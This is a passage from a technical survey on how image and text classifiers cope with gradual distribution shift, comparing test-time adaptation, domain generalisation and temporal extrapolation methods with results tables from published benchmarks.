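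If the fruit scale assigns a photograph probabilities of 60% for strawberry and 40% for raspberry, the entropy is 0.67. A step that changes these to 90% and 10% lowers the entropy to 0.33. This is an improvement if the fruit is a strawberry, but if it is a raspberry, the step has strengthened a mistake and may cause others, since γ and β apply to every image. A classifier that always answered "strawberry" with complete certainty would have an entropy of zero.

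SAR (sharpness-aware reliable entropy minimisation) reduces this risk by leaving out images whose predictions have high entropy. Schirmer and colleagues set the limit at 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 0.92 for ten classes. At that limit, SAR keeps an image whose predicted probability is split 60/40 between two classes but drops one split evenly between three, which has an entropy of 1.10. SAR also looks for values of γ and β near which the entropy changes little, so that a misleading update does less damage, and it returns to the source model if the entropy of the batches falls too low.

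CoTTA (continual test-time adaptation) uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's parameters θ' slowly follow the student's parameters θ:

θ' ← m θ' + (1 − m) θ

With m = 0.999, each update moves the teacher only a thousandth of the way towards the student. For images with uncertain predictions, the teacher averages its predictions over several altered copies. At every step, CoTTA resets a small random share of the parameters to their original values to keep the model from drifting too far. CoTTA is slow because it updates the whole network. On the satellite images, Schirmer and colleagues measured a running time 200 times that of the unadapted model, compared with 6.4 times for Tent.

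### Changing only the last step

The layers before the last one turn an image into a list of numbers h, called its representation. The last layer has a list of weights w_k for each class k, and the network predicts the class with the highest w_k · h.

T3A (test-time template adjuster) keeps the feature extractor h fixed and replaces each class weight vector w_k with a running average of the representations that the model has assigned to class k with low entropy. If the design of phones changes slowly and shifts their representations, the average for the phone class shifts too, provided that the model still assigns enough of the new phones to that class with low entropy.

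LAME (Laplacian adjusted maximum-likelihood estimation) revises the source model's predictions for a batch and leaves its parameters unchanged. The revised predictions stay close to the originals, but images with similar representations tend to get the same label. In a batch of one, the image has no neighbours, so its prediction does not change.

### Why normalisation suits noise and blur

Noise changes the responses of a filter in an early layer whatever the picture shows, so the mean and spread of its output channel change in roughly the same way for all classes. Recentring and rescaling the channel removes much of that change.

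Burns and Steinhardt tested this on several kinds of shift. The accuracies below are in per cent:

| Test images | Stored statistics | New statistics |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.8 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3 | 83.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 |
| ImageNetV2, newly collected photographs | 63.2 | 60.9 |

They conclude that the method mainly helps when local image statistics, such as contrast and fine texture, change. The losses on the clean and newly collected photographs arose partly because training images are usually cropped and flipped at random, so their statistics differ slightly from those of unaltered images. Computing the new statistics on images with the same random alterations prevented this loss.

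The gain also depends on the corruption. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested all 75 combinations of type and severity in CIFAR-10-C. New statistics raised accuracy by an average of 25.9 points for noise and 14.4 for blur, but only 7.3 for digital effects and 4.6 for weather. Each of the three methods tested lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 cases, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast where the source model was already at least 90% accurate. Gradual change also starts mildly, so adaptation may do more harm than good in the first months after release.

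Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, approached the question from the other side. They retrained one part of a network at a time on a small set of labelled images from the new distribution, to see which part most needed changing. On CIFAR-10-C, retraining only the first block of layers beat retraining the whole network by almost three points. They then did the same with two natural shifts, tissue images from a new hospital and the satellite images from *WILDS*:

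| Layers retrained | Tissue images | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| First layer (embedding) | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer only | 90.1 | 36.9 |

For the hospital images, which differ in lighting and processing between hospitals, the first layer was the best one to change. For the satellite images, changing the last three layers worked best, which Lee and colleagues attribute to differences between regions in the shape and spacing of buildings. The satellite data mix changes of region and time, so the result cannot be attributed to time alone. It suggests that when the content of the images changes, the later layers should be adapted. But changing only the last layer achieved little, so T3A and LAME may also help little with such shifts, since they can only reuse features that the network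 already computes.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when adapting to corrupted images without labels. They used MEMO, which updates a model to lower the entropy of its average prediction over altered copies of one image. When the updates accumulated over ImageNet-C, changing only the first block raised accuracy from 46.5% to 49.0%, whereas changing all layers reduced it to 1.8%.

### How recentring puts a class on the threshold

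An example with a single feature shows how new statistics can harm a classifier. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 in class A and 2 in class B, and the classifier predicts B whenever the feature exceeds 1. Both classes were equally common in training, so the stored mean is 1.

If fog adds 3 to every image, the classes move from 0 and 2 to 3 and 5, and the classifier labels everything B. A balanced batch now has a mean of 4. Recentring it to 1 subtracts 3 from every value, which moves the classes back. A balanced batch without fog already has a mean of 1, so recentring leaves it unchanged.

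Recentring fails on a batch without fog that contains only class A. The batch mean is 0, so recentring adds 1 to every value. This moves the class A mean to 1, exactly on the threshold, and about half of the images get the wrong label. The same happens to a batch of only class B, whose mean moves down from 2 to 1. In both cases, recentring corrects for a shift in the feature when only the mix of classes has changed.

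A less extreme mix can also raise the error rate. Burns and Steinhardt consider a case where seven out of eight images belong to one class. If class A is the common one, the batch mean is 0.25 in the units used here. Recentring moves class A up to 0.75, and with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, its error rate rises from 2% to 31%.

Early layers are less vulnerable because they detect edges and colours, which occur in every class. Burns and Steinhardt updated the statistics of a network with 37 normalisation layers on corrupted images from a single class, and accuracy fell below 50%. When they left the last 16 layers unchanged, accuracy stayed high.

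Structural change can cause the same trouble even when the class frequencies stay fixed. In another example from the same paper, one class consists of two kinds of image, with feature means of −9 and −1, and the classifier is right about either kind when the feature is below 0. These could be phones with touchscreens, at −9, and phones with keys, at −1. Touchscreen phones go from half of all phones to three quarters, which lowers the class mean from −5 to −7. If the class is normalised on its own, as in the paper for simplicity, the mean for phones with keys moves from −1 to about 1.9. The classifier's error rate on them rises from 16% to 95%, although these phones look exactly as they did before.

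### Seven methods on noise and on time-stamped images

Schirmer and colleagues made the most direct comparison between corruptions and gradual change. To test STAD, their method for following each class over time, they ran it alongside seven existing methods. Besides those described above, these included SHOT, which trains the layers before the last one to give confident predictions that, taken together, are spread over the classes.

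The school portraits dated from 1970 to 2013, and the models had been trained on portraits from earlier years. The product photographs dated from 2012 to 2020, with training data from 2009 to 2011. The satellite images dated from 2013 to 2017, with training data from 2002 to 2012. The comparison was a stream of CIFAR-10-C images with increasingly severe corruption. Each year of portraits formed one batch, and the other datasets used batches of 64 or 100 images.

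Accuracy in per cent, with the classes in mixed order, was as follows:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | School portraits | Products | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 73.46 | 81.30 | 56.59 | 68.94 |
| New statistics | 85.41 | 84.54 | 45.72 | 67.60 |
| Tent | 87.57 | 84.53 | 45.73 | 67.86 |
| CoTTA | 88.23 | 84.35 | 46.13 | 68.50 |
| SHOT | 86.69 | 85.17 | 45.93 | 68.02 |
| SAR | 85.46 | 84.54 | 45.78 | 67.87 |
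| T3A | 74.94 | 83.49 | 57.63 | 66.77 |
| LAME | 73.48 | 81.60 | 56.67 | 68.32 |

The unadapted satellite model scores much higher here than the 54.07% that Yao and colleagues measured for the same years, and the reason is unclear. The methods can still be compared fairly because they all start from the same networks.

The first five methods gained at least 11.9 points on the corrupted images. Those images changed gradually too, so gradual change alone does not make the methods fail. On the product photographs, they lost more than ten points. Their scores there were within half a point of each other, although they differ greatly in what they do after updating the statistics, so the update itself probably caused the loss.

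Some of the loss could come from estimating the statistics on only 100 images. CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected photographs, gives a rough idea of how much, because it has the same number of classes and was tested with the same batch size. The loss from using new statistics there was 1.8 points, compared with 10.9 on the products. The rest of the loss on the products fits the example of the two kinds of phone, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

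None of the seven methods beat the unadapted model on the satellite data. T3A raised accuracy on the product data by one point, about as much as the unadapted model's accuracy varied between training runs.

Normalisation sometimes helps with gradual change. On the school portraits, all seven methods helped, and new normalisation statistics added 3.2 points. The size of that gain is uncertain because the unadapted models varied by 4.2 points between runs, but adaptation also halved that variation.

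One possible reason is that the task has only two classes, of roughly equal size, so recentring can correct a change that affects only one of them. In the example with one feature, suppose that class A stays at 0 and class B moves from 2 to 1, so that half of B is now misclassified. The mean of a balanced batch falls to 0.5. Recentring adds 0.5, which puts the classes at 0.5 and 1.5, on either side of the threshold. Another possible reason is that the quality of the photographs and scans also changed over the decades, which resembles a corruption.

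These results are a best case for the methods with settings to tune, because Schirmer and colleagues tried a range of settings on each time-stamped dataset and reported the best. An operator without labels cannot choose settings this way. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* that a poor choice of step size and number of steps lowered Tent's accuracy on noisy images by up to 59 points. Even when they used the true labels to pick the best number of steps for each batch, accuracy soon dropped in later batches, because each choice also affected the model's starting point for the next batch. Poor tuning cannot explain the loss from new statistics on the products, since that method had no settings to tune.

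### Streams sorted by class

In a second test, Schirmer and colleagues sorted the images by class, with the classes in random order. The accuracies were:

| Method | School portraits | Products | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 81.30 | 56.59 | 68.94 |
| New statistics | 70.47 | 14.48 | 10.14 |
| Tent | 70.47 | 14.49 | 10.21 |
| CoTTA | 66.12 | 14.71 | 10.19 |
| SAR | 70.47 | 14.63 | 10.27 |
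| T3A | 83.46 | 57.32 | 66.83 |
| LAME | 82.70 | 69.37 | 83.05 |

Most batches now contain a single class, as in the example where recentring puts class A on the threshold. On the land-use data, which has 62 classes, accuracy fell to about 10%. The fall on the portraits could be due to the single-class batches or to their smaller size, because Schirmer and colleagues also reduced each batch from a whole year of images to 64.

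This ordering is extreme. A satellite passing over a city may photograph many similar buildings in a row, but not every shopping mall in the dataset followed by every road bridge. The result shows that the methods depend on batches that mix classes, but it does not measure how much accuracy a normal deployment would lose.

Zhao and colleagues tested less extreme orders. Their benchmark, TTAB, includes streams of CIFAR-10 images in which a parameter α controls how uneven the mix of classes is. At α = 0.01, the most uneven mix, new statistics raised the error rate from 7.8% to 77.8%. At α = 1, the rate still rose from 6.5% to 18.2%. T3A, which changes only the last layer, also made more errors than the unadapted model in these streams, though far fewer than the model with new statistics.

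LAME's gain of 14 points on the satellite images comes from their order. If neighbouring images in a batch share a class, giving them the same label corrects many mistakes. When the order was mixed, leaving only the change over time, LAME lost 0.6 points. An operator whose inputs arrive in runs of one class might well want this gain, but the gain has little to do with the model's age.

Very small batches cause similar failures. When the new statistics came from one image at a time, accuracy was 73.3% on the portraits, 11.1% on the products and 3.5% on the satellite images. LAME left accuracy unchanged, and T3A did about as well as with larger batches. Operators can partly avoid this problem by collecting images until the batch is large and mixed. But a fruit scale has to respond before the next customer arrives, so it could only use statistics from earlier fruit.

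### Natural shifts other than time

New statistics also help less on natural shifts in other benchmarks, with exceptions. In TTAB, they raised the error rate from 12.8% to 19.0% on CIFAR-10.1 and barely changed it on Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in photographs, clip art and other styles. But they lowered it from 39.5% to 27.6% on PACS, which also combines photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches. A change of drawing style alters the texture of every class, so in this respect it is more like a corruption than like a new generation of phones.

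Yu and colleagues obtained the reverse ranking for T3A. On ImageNet-C, it was slightly worse than no adaptation, while Tent raised accuracy from 18.2% to 43.8%. On Office-Home, T3A was the most accurate of the methods that adapt as images arrive, at 63.8% compared with 59.8% for the unadapted model. They suggest that the means and variances inside the network change little under natural shifts, so normalisation has little to correct. They also note that their networks for the natural shifts had an extra layer before the last one, which may have given T3A better features.

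### What happens over millions of images

Schirmer and colleagues' product stream had only a little over 400 batches, so accumulated updates are unlikely to explain the losses on it, especially as the method without any learned updates lost just as much. But a long stream can also ruin a model by itself, even when the content of the images stays the same.

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for this, CCC (Continuously Changing Corruptions). Each image has two corruptions. Over a stream of 7.5 million images, one weakens in small steps while the other strengthens, then a third replaces the one that has faded, and the process repeats. The severities are chosen to keep an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy roughly constant throughout, at one of three levels of difficulty, so harder images cannot explain a decline in an adapted model's accuracy. The 27 streams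 differ in difficulty, speed of change and the order of the corruptions.

The average accuracies for a ResNet-50 were:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Press and colleagues report that all the state-of-the-art methods except EATA eventually became less accurate than the unadapted model. EATA filters out unreliable and repetitive images and penalises parameters for moving away from their original values. Updating only the statistics also kept accuracy above that of the unadapted model. These are recomputed for each batch, so errors cannot build up. With a different kind of network, a vision transformer, EATA did worse than no adaptation, scoring 38.5% on the medium streams against 42.0%.

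The paper's own method, RDumb, uses EATA's filters without the penalty and returns to the source model every 1,000 batches. It beat EATA in all three columns and reached 50.2% with the vision transformer. Resetting loses little accuracy because the model adapts quickly to a new corruption. Accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then declined slowly. The reset interval made little difference in a test on other corruptions, where accuracy was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 batches and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

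Short tests miss this collapse. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse when they ran Tent for 256 batches of changing corruptions without a reset, but a CCC stream has about 117,000 batches. An operator should test adaptation on a stream as long as the planned period of use before leaving it switched on.

Resets may be less useful for structural change. In CCC, all the pictures come from the ImageNet validation set, so the source model is as good a starting point at the end of the stream as at the beginning. But a model trained on pictures of phones from 2011 becomes a worse starting point every year. A reset would remove its accumulated errors, but also whatever it had correctly learned about newer phones.

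### The same division in CLIP

Most of these experiments used networks trained on a single dataset. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* updates the comparison with TTABC, a benchmark of more than 20 adaptation methods for CLIP. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its representation with that of a short text for each class, so the text representations replace the weights w_k.

The version of CLIP in this study is a vision transformer, which normalises each image separately. Methods such as Tent therefore adjust the scale and offset of the normalisation layers but do not take means from the batch. The following selection shows average accuracy on ImageNet-C and on four natural shifts, which include sketches, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs:

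| Method | What it changes | Corruptions | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | Nothing | 25.51 | 57.20 |
| Tent | Normalisation layers | 26.94 | 57.55 |
| SAR | Normalisation layers | 31.62 | 57.47 |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers | 34.98 | 57.86 |
| TPS | Class prototypes | 27.43 | 63.01 |
| DoTA | Stored class statistics | 25.81 | 62.53 |
| ZERO | Only the predictions | 22.95 | 60.93 |

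DeYO resembles SAR but chooses images partly by how the prediction depends on local patches. TPS learns a small correction to the representation of each class. DoTA keeps running statistics of the images it has assigned to each class. ZERO makes altered copies of an image and takes a vote among the most confident predictions.

Methods that adjust normalisation did best on corruptions but gained less than a point on natural shifts, where methods that work on prototypes or predictions did best. One of these, ZERO, did worse than unadapted CLIP on corruptions. The division between early and late parts of a model therefore holds for a very different network. The large gap between Tent and DeYO shows that the choice of images to learn from also matters a lot.

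Sorted streams did much less damage here. The study attributes this to CLIP's broad knowledge of the classes. It is also likely that CLIP's normalisation helped, because it does not depend on the other images in the batch. Long streams could still reduce accuracy. TPT, which adjusts the text descriptions to lower the entropy, normally resets for each image. When the researchers let its updates accumulate, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended at about 3%.

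None of the natural shifts in TTABC is based on the dates of the images. Prototype methods succeed on sketches and renditions, which show familiar objects in an unfamiliar style, but they may not do as well on objects that have themselves changed. The product photographs would be a poor test of this, because CLIP's training data may include images of most of those phones.

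## Training in advance for later data

Adaptation needs incoming data, so it can only begin after release. Before release, developers have no data from the later period, not even unlabelled inputs, but they can choose how to train on the data they have, which often cover many years. Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, ignores the dates and looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are) across all the examples. Other methods use the dates to find what stayed the same over the years or to project the changes forward.

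### Looking for what stayed the same

Domain generalisation means training on several known distributions, called domains, in the hope of doing well on an unseen one. Much of it relies on invariance, the idea that a feature with the same relation to the label in every known domain will probably keep that relation in the next one.

Suppose developers have school portraits from three decades and two cues for telling male from female students. The accuracies are invented, in per cent:

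| Cue | 1940s | 1950s | 1960s | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 94 | 88 | 82 | 88 |
| Face shape | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

A classifier trained in the ordinary way would rely mostly on hair, which is the better cue on average. But if hair's accuracy keeps falling by six points a decade, it will be only 76% for portraits from the 1970s, and face shape would be the better cue.

IRM (invariant risk minimisation) is meant to make that choice by looking for a representation for which the same last layer is best in every domain. An exact search is too slow, so the usual version adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty for each domain is the squared slope of the loss as the network's outputs are rescaled. If the slope is zero in every domain, a different scale would not lower the loss in any of them. Hair fails this test because its reliability changes, so the best weight on it differs between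 decades.

CORAL (correlation alignment) makes the features look alike in every domain. It minimises

L + λ Σ_{d<e} ( ‖m_d − m_e‖² + ‖C_d − C_e‖² )

where L is the ordinary loss, m_d and C_d are the mean and covariance of the features in domain d, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty does not involve the labels. If hair gets longer every decade, the mean of that feature changes, and CORAL discourages the network from using it, however well it predicts the label.

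GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss in the worst domain:

min over θ of max over d of L_d(θ)

In the example, GroupDRO would choose hair, because hair's worst decade (82%) is better than face shape's (80%). GroupDRO protects against a return of the worst past decade, or any mixture of past decades, but not against a decade worse than all of them.

### Turning years into domains

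All three methods require training data with boundaries between domains. Data from two hospitals has an obvious boundary, but a stream of dated portraits has none. In *Wild-Time*, Yao and colleagues slid a window of L periods along the T training periods and treated each position as a domain, which gives T − L + 1 overlapping domains. With seven years and a three-year window, the domains are years 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–6 and 5–7. The windows were five years long for the portraits, three for the satellite images and four for the paper titles.

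Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so an invariance method has few differences to compare. The overlap also gives the years unequal weight, because Yao and colleagues drew training examples evenly from the windows. In the seven-year example, with equally many examples per year, year 7 is in only one window and supplies 1/15 of the training examples, while years 3, 4 and 5 supply 3/15 each. In ordinary training, every year would supply 1/7, so the most recent year, which is often the most like the future, gets less than half its normal weight.

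Yao and colleagues also tried non-overlapping windows. On the satellite images, this raised GroupDRO's accuracy from 43.87% to 48.67% and IRM's from 45.00% to 49.67%, both still below the 54.07% from ordinary training. On the portraits, it lowered IRM's accuracy from 80.46% to 77.21%.

### Ordinary training and its rivals

The 2022 comparison in *Wild-Time* covered 13 approaches. Besides ordinary training, there were five that aim at invariance, four that train on the periods in order, two that first learn from images without labels, and one that averages the parameters from different moments of training. The following selection shows performance on later data, in per cent, with overlapping windows:

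| Method | Portraits | Satellite images | Return to hospital | Death in hospital (AUC) | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.50 | 54.07 | 61.33 | 72.89 | 70.42 | 45.94 |
| CORAL | 77.53 | 49.43 | 57.31 | 77.98 | 70.05 | 42.32 |
| IRM | 80.46 | 45.00 | 56.53 | 76.16 | 70.21 | 35.75 |
| GroupDRO | 77.06 | 43.87 | 56.12 | 76.88 | 69.53 | 39.06 |
| LISA | 83.65 | 52.33 | 56.90 | 76.34 | 69.99 | 47.82 |
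| Fine-tuning through time | 81.98 | 44.25 | 62.19 | 63.37 | 69.59 | 50.31 |
| Parameter averaging | 84.25 | 54.06 | 59.10 | 69.53 | 70.98 | 44.36 |

LISA blends pairs of examples that have the same label. Fine-tuning through time continues training the model on each period in order, ending with the newest data.

No family of methods consistently beat ordinary training. All five invariance methods did better at predicting deaths, with CORAL gaining 5.1 points, but ordinary training varied by 9.0 points between its three runs on that task. The invariance methods were all compared with the same three runs, so they would all appear better if those runs happened to score low.

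The gain of 4.4 points from fine-tuning on paper titles is more convincing, because ordinary training varied by only one point there. Fine-tuning also improved two other language models by 3.5 and 4.5 points. Yao and colleagues explain that fine-tuning biases a model towards the last few periods, which should help with titles because their mix of subjects changes from year to year. However, fine-tuning lost almost ten points on the satellite images.

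Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, repeated part of the comparison with a cut that moves forward through the data. These are average accuracies over the following years:

| Method | Portraits | Satellite images | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all past data | 92.10 | 32.76 | 69.37 | 42.81 |
| CORAL | 88.59 | 31.84 | 68.69 | 41.73 |
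| GroupDRO | 86.37 | 30.77 | 67.55 | 40.58 |
| Fine-tuning through time | 92.64 | 32.27 | 70.59 | 47.34 |

CORAL, GroupDRO and IRM did worse than ordinary training on all four datasets, though IRM's results on portraits and titles are identical to another method's, which suggests a copying error. Fine-tuning again did clearly better on titles, and this time it lost only half a point on the satellite images.

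Developers can also combine pooling with fine-tuning. *Seq-to-Final* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2024) compared 16 methods for using old data when the last known period has few labelled examples. The tests used artificial sequences of image changes, such as noise, rotation and new subclasses, and the school portraits, divided by decade. Methods that used the order of the periods had no advantage. Training on all the older data together and then fine-tuning on the last period often did well. The target was the last known period, not a future one, but the method is simple enough to be a sensible default before release.

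### Invariance in intensive care

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested the same ideas on hospital records with more repetitions, training 20 networks for every combination of task and method. The records covered adults admitted to intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, in four groups of three years. Four hours after admission, a network had to predict whether the patient would die within a week, stay more than three further days, develop sepsis within a week or need invasive ventilation within a day.

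Ordinary networks were first trained on data from 2008–2010 and tested on later patients. The effect of time differed between tasks and was largest for sepsis, where the AUC dropped by up to 9.0 points.

For the main comparison, Guo and colleagues trained on data from 2008–2016 and tested on data from 2017–2019. They used the year groups as domains for IRM, GroupDRO and three methods that match distributions, including CORAL and adversarial learning. Adversarial learning trains a second network to predict the period from the main network's features, while the main network learns features that make this prediction fail. They also tested unsupervised domain adaptation, in which the three matching methods could use data from 100 to 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019.

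Neither approach made the networks more robust. The differences in AUC from ordinary training on the same years ranged from −0.003 to 0.050. It is not obvious which AUC was subtracted from which, but the larger figure is presumably a loss, since Guo and colleagues conclude that the methods failed. Extending ordinary training from 2010 to 2016 raised the AUC by up to 0.049, and training on 2017–2019 itself raised it by up to a further 0.071.

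They translated the sepsis results into what doctors would see among 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if the system raised an alarm at a predicted risk of 10%:

| Training | Tested on | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| Ordinary, 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| Ordinary, 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| Adversarial, 2008–2016 plus 1,500 unlabelled patients | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
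| Ordinary, 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Tuning the strength of each penalty on validation patients from 2014–2016 usually led to small values that hardly affected training, so the networks trained for robustness were close to ordinary ones. Larger values did not help either.

Guo and colleagues suggest pretraining on broader data as an alternative. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* tested this approach with networks pretrained on large numbers of unlabelled health records and found that it improved robustness to shift over time.

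### Why invariance helped so little

Invariance methods fail to help partly because gradual shift has no sharp boundaries. These methods learn from contrasts between domains, and the contrast between consecutive years is weak. But the hospital study used separate three-year groups and still found no benefit, so the lack of sharp boundaries cannot be the whole explanation.

A feature that was stable across past periods can also change later. A method trained only on phones with buttons would have classed the buttons as a stable feature, which was correct given the evidence available. Data from several past periods can show which features have already changed, but not which will change next.

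Matching feature distributions also causes errors when class frequencies change over time. Suppose a fruit scale has to tell strawberries from raspberries, and strawberries make up 50% of the berries in April and 80% in June. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both months, the last layer must predict "strawberry" for the same percentage p of berries in both. The error rate in each month is at least the difference between p and the true percentage of strawberries, which is |p − 50| points in April and |p − 80| points in June. These differences add up to at least 30 points for any p. If p is 65, for example, at least 15% of the predictions are wrong in each month.

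The harm can be worse if the June berries have no labels, as in unsupervised domain adaptation. Training can then reach perfect accuracy on April's labels with p = 50%, but at least 30% of the June answers will be wrong. The features match and the training loss is low, so checking them would not reveal these errors.

CORAL matches only means and covariances, and a small λ allows some differences to remain, so the actual damage is usually smaller. Class frequencies changed in every *Wild-Time* dataset, so this damage is a plausible reason for some of the losses there. It is a weaker explanation for the sepsis results, because the share of patients who developed sepsis barely changed, from 10.8% in 2014–2016 to 10.6% in 2017–2019. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that matching fails when the link between features and outcome changes, which may explain the sepsis results better.

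### Continuing the trend

If change has a direction, it might be possible to train a model for it in advance. Temporal domain generalisation methods train on a sequence of dated domains and aim to produce a classifier for a later date. *FreKoo++* (2026) distinguishes a discrete version of the problem, where the target is the next period, from a continuous version, where the time gaps between domains can be uneven and the method should produce parameters θ(t) for any future time t.

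This only works if the direction of change lasts. Suppose a classifier separates phones from tablets by screen size, and the best threshold was 4 inches two years ago, 5 last year and 6 this year. The latest model uses 6, and extrapolation gives 7 for next year:

| Best threshold next year | Error of the latest model | Error of extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (the trend continues) | 1 | 0 |
| 6 (the trend stops) | 0 | 1 |
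| 5 (the trend reverses) | 1 | 2 |

Trends sometimes reverse. A trend fitted to smiles in the school portraits up to the 1950s would have predicted the wrong direction of change for the 1960s.

Methods for neural networks usually extrapolate the network's parameters. *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (Bai, Ling and Zhao, 2022) introduced DRAIN, which does this with a recurrent network, a network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory. At each step s, the recurrent network generates the parameters ω_s of a classifier, and training adjusts the recurrent network until that classifier does well on the data of period s. The parameters and the memory feed into the next step. After the last known period T, the recurrent network runs once more and outputs ω_{T+1}, the parameters of the classifier for the coming period. Bai and colleagues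 assume that the distribution changes smoothly and follows a pattern, and they test only one period ahead.

Parameters are hard to extrapolate partly because different parameters can give the same classifier. Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their connections, reorders the parameters without changing any predictions. The difference between two separately trained networks may therefore have nothing to do with time. Madaan and colleagues illustrated this with artificial data whose true parameters followed a smooth curve. Extrapolation worked for linear regression, where the data determine the parameters, but was unreliable for a neural network.

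With real data, they therefore trained each model starting from the previous one, which keeps the parameters close together, and continued the last step in a straight line:

θ_future = θ_t + α (θ_t − θ_{t−1})

Here α sets how far to step. Accuracy was lower than with θ_t alone, at 81.8% against 92.6% on the portraits and 40.7% against 47.3% on paper titles. On a news-summarisation task, the researchers even used future data to choose α. The best value kept changing and was often below 1 or negative, so stepping backwards would sometimes have been better. They argue that no method can guarantee future performance without assumptions about how the data will change. They did not test DRAIN because methods of that kind needed too much computation for their models.

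### Results on rotating data

Two recent methods avoid predicting every parameter. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, start from a pretrained network and describe its update at time t as

ΔW(t) = B F_t A

A and B are the same in every period, and only the small square matrix F_t changes. In the main version of the method, called LoTiC, F_t is the matrix exponential exp(tM), where training determines M. This form describes steady rotation, growth or decay, and inserting a later t gives F_t for a future date. This assumes that the best parameters follow a simple path that continues beyond the known data. If the drift stops, the formula still keeps changing F_t.

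Rotating data suit this assumption unusually well. Cai, Song and colleagues turned two sets of images or points by 18 degrees per period, trained on the first 15 periods and tested on the last five. These are error rates in per cent, for networks with 66 and 86 million parameters:

| Method | Two crescents of points | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 18.5 | 20.0 |
| Last known period only | 12.7 | 45.9 |
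| DRAIN | 21.4 | 61.8 |
| Koodos | 11.9 | 61.3 |
| FreKoo | 11.8 | 28.7 |
| LoTiC | 0.6 | 8.6 |

Koodos and FreKoo are successors of DRAIN. On the crescent data, Koodos was still accurate one period ahead, but its decision boundary then stopped rotating, which a test on the next period alone would not have shown.

The 20 periods make up a full circle, so the last test period is only 18 degrees from the first training period. The test therefore partly measures how well a model fills a gap between known angles. This probably helps models trained in the ordinary way on the digits, since their training data includes images close to the final ones.

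### Results on real data

The advantage was smaller and less regular on real data. Cai, Song and colleagues obtained these error rates:

| Data and pretrained network | Ordinary training | Fine-tuning through time | TEA | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, DINOv2-B | 13.8 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 9.3 |
| Headlines, DistilBERT | 29.2 | 29.1 | 30.1 | 28.4 |
| Headlines, LLaMA-3 | 19.3 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.0 |
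| Paper titles, DistilBERT | 54.1 | 56.9 | 53.4 | 51.8 |
| Paper titles, LLaMA-3 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

LoTiC has a clear lead on the portraits, but the lead depends on the form of F_t. When a recurrent network generated F_t, the error was 12.9%, worse than that of plain fine-tuning through time. A developer would have to choose the right form before seeing any later portraits. On headlines, LoTiC gained less than a point over ordinary training with either network shown. LLaMA-3's training data extend beyond the test years, so its low error rates are weak evidence of forecasting ability, although the comparison between methods is still fair.

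Fine-tuning through time did very well on paper titles in the earlier comparisons. Here, it did worse than ordinary training when the model was DistilBERT but was the best method when the model was LLaMA-3. Its benefit evidently depends on details of the training as well as on the data.

*Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (Liu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more cautious method, temporal experts averaging (TEA). TEA trains one network on all the periods, then fine-tunes a slightly different copy, or expert, for each. It reduces the differences between the experts to a few main directions, forecasts where the next period will lie along them, and averages the experts' parameters, giving more weight to the experts closest to the forecast.

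The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the result always lies between known models. A wrong forecast therefore does limited harm, though it may still favour the wrong experts. In return, TEA cannot go beyond what the experts have learned. Its average accuracies on later data were:

| Method | Portraits | Satellite images | CLEAR-10 | CLEAR-100 | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
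| Ordinary training | 88.46 | 59.76 | 81.20 | 63.19 | 71.50 |
| Gradient interpolation | 96.37 | 50.83 | 71.31 | 51.06 | 66.32 |
| Averaging without dates (DiWA) | 95.36 | 60.77 | 81.17 | 64.71 | 71.51 |
| TEA | 95.95 | 62.45 | 83.16 | 66.96 | 72.12 |

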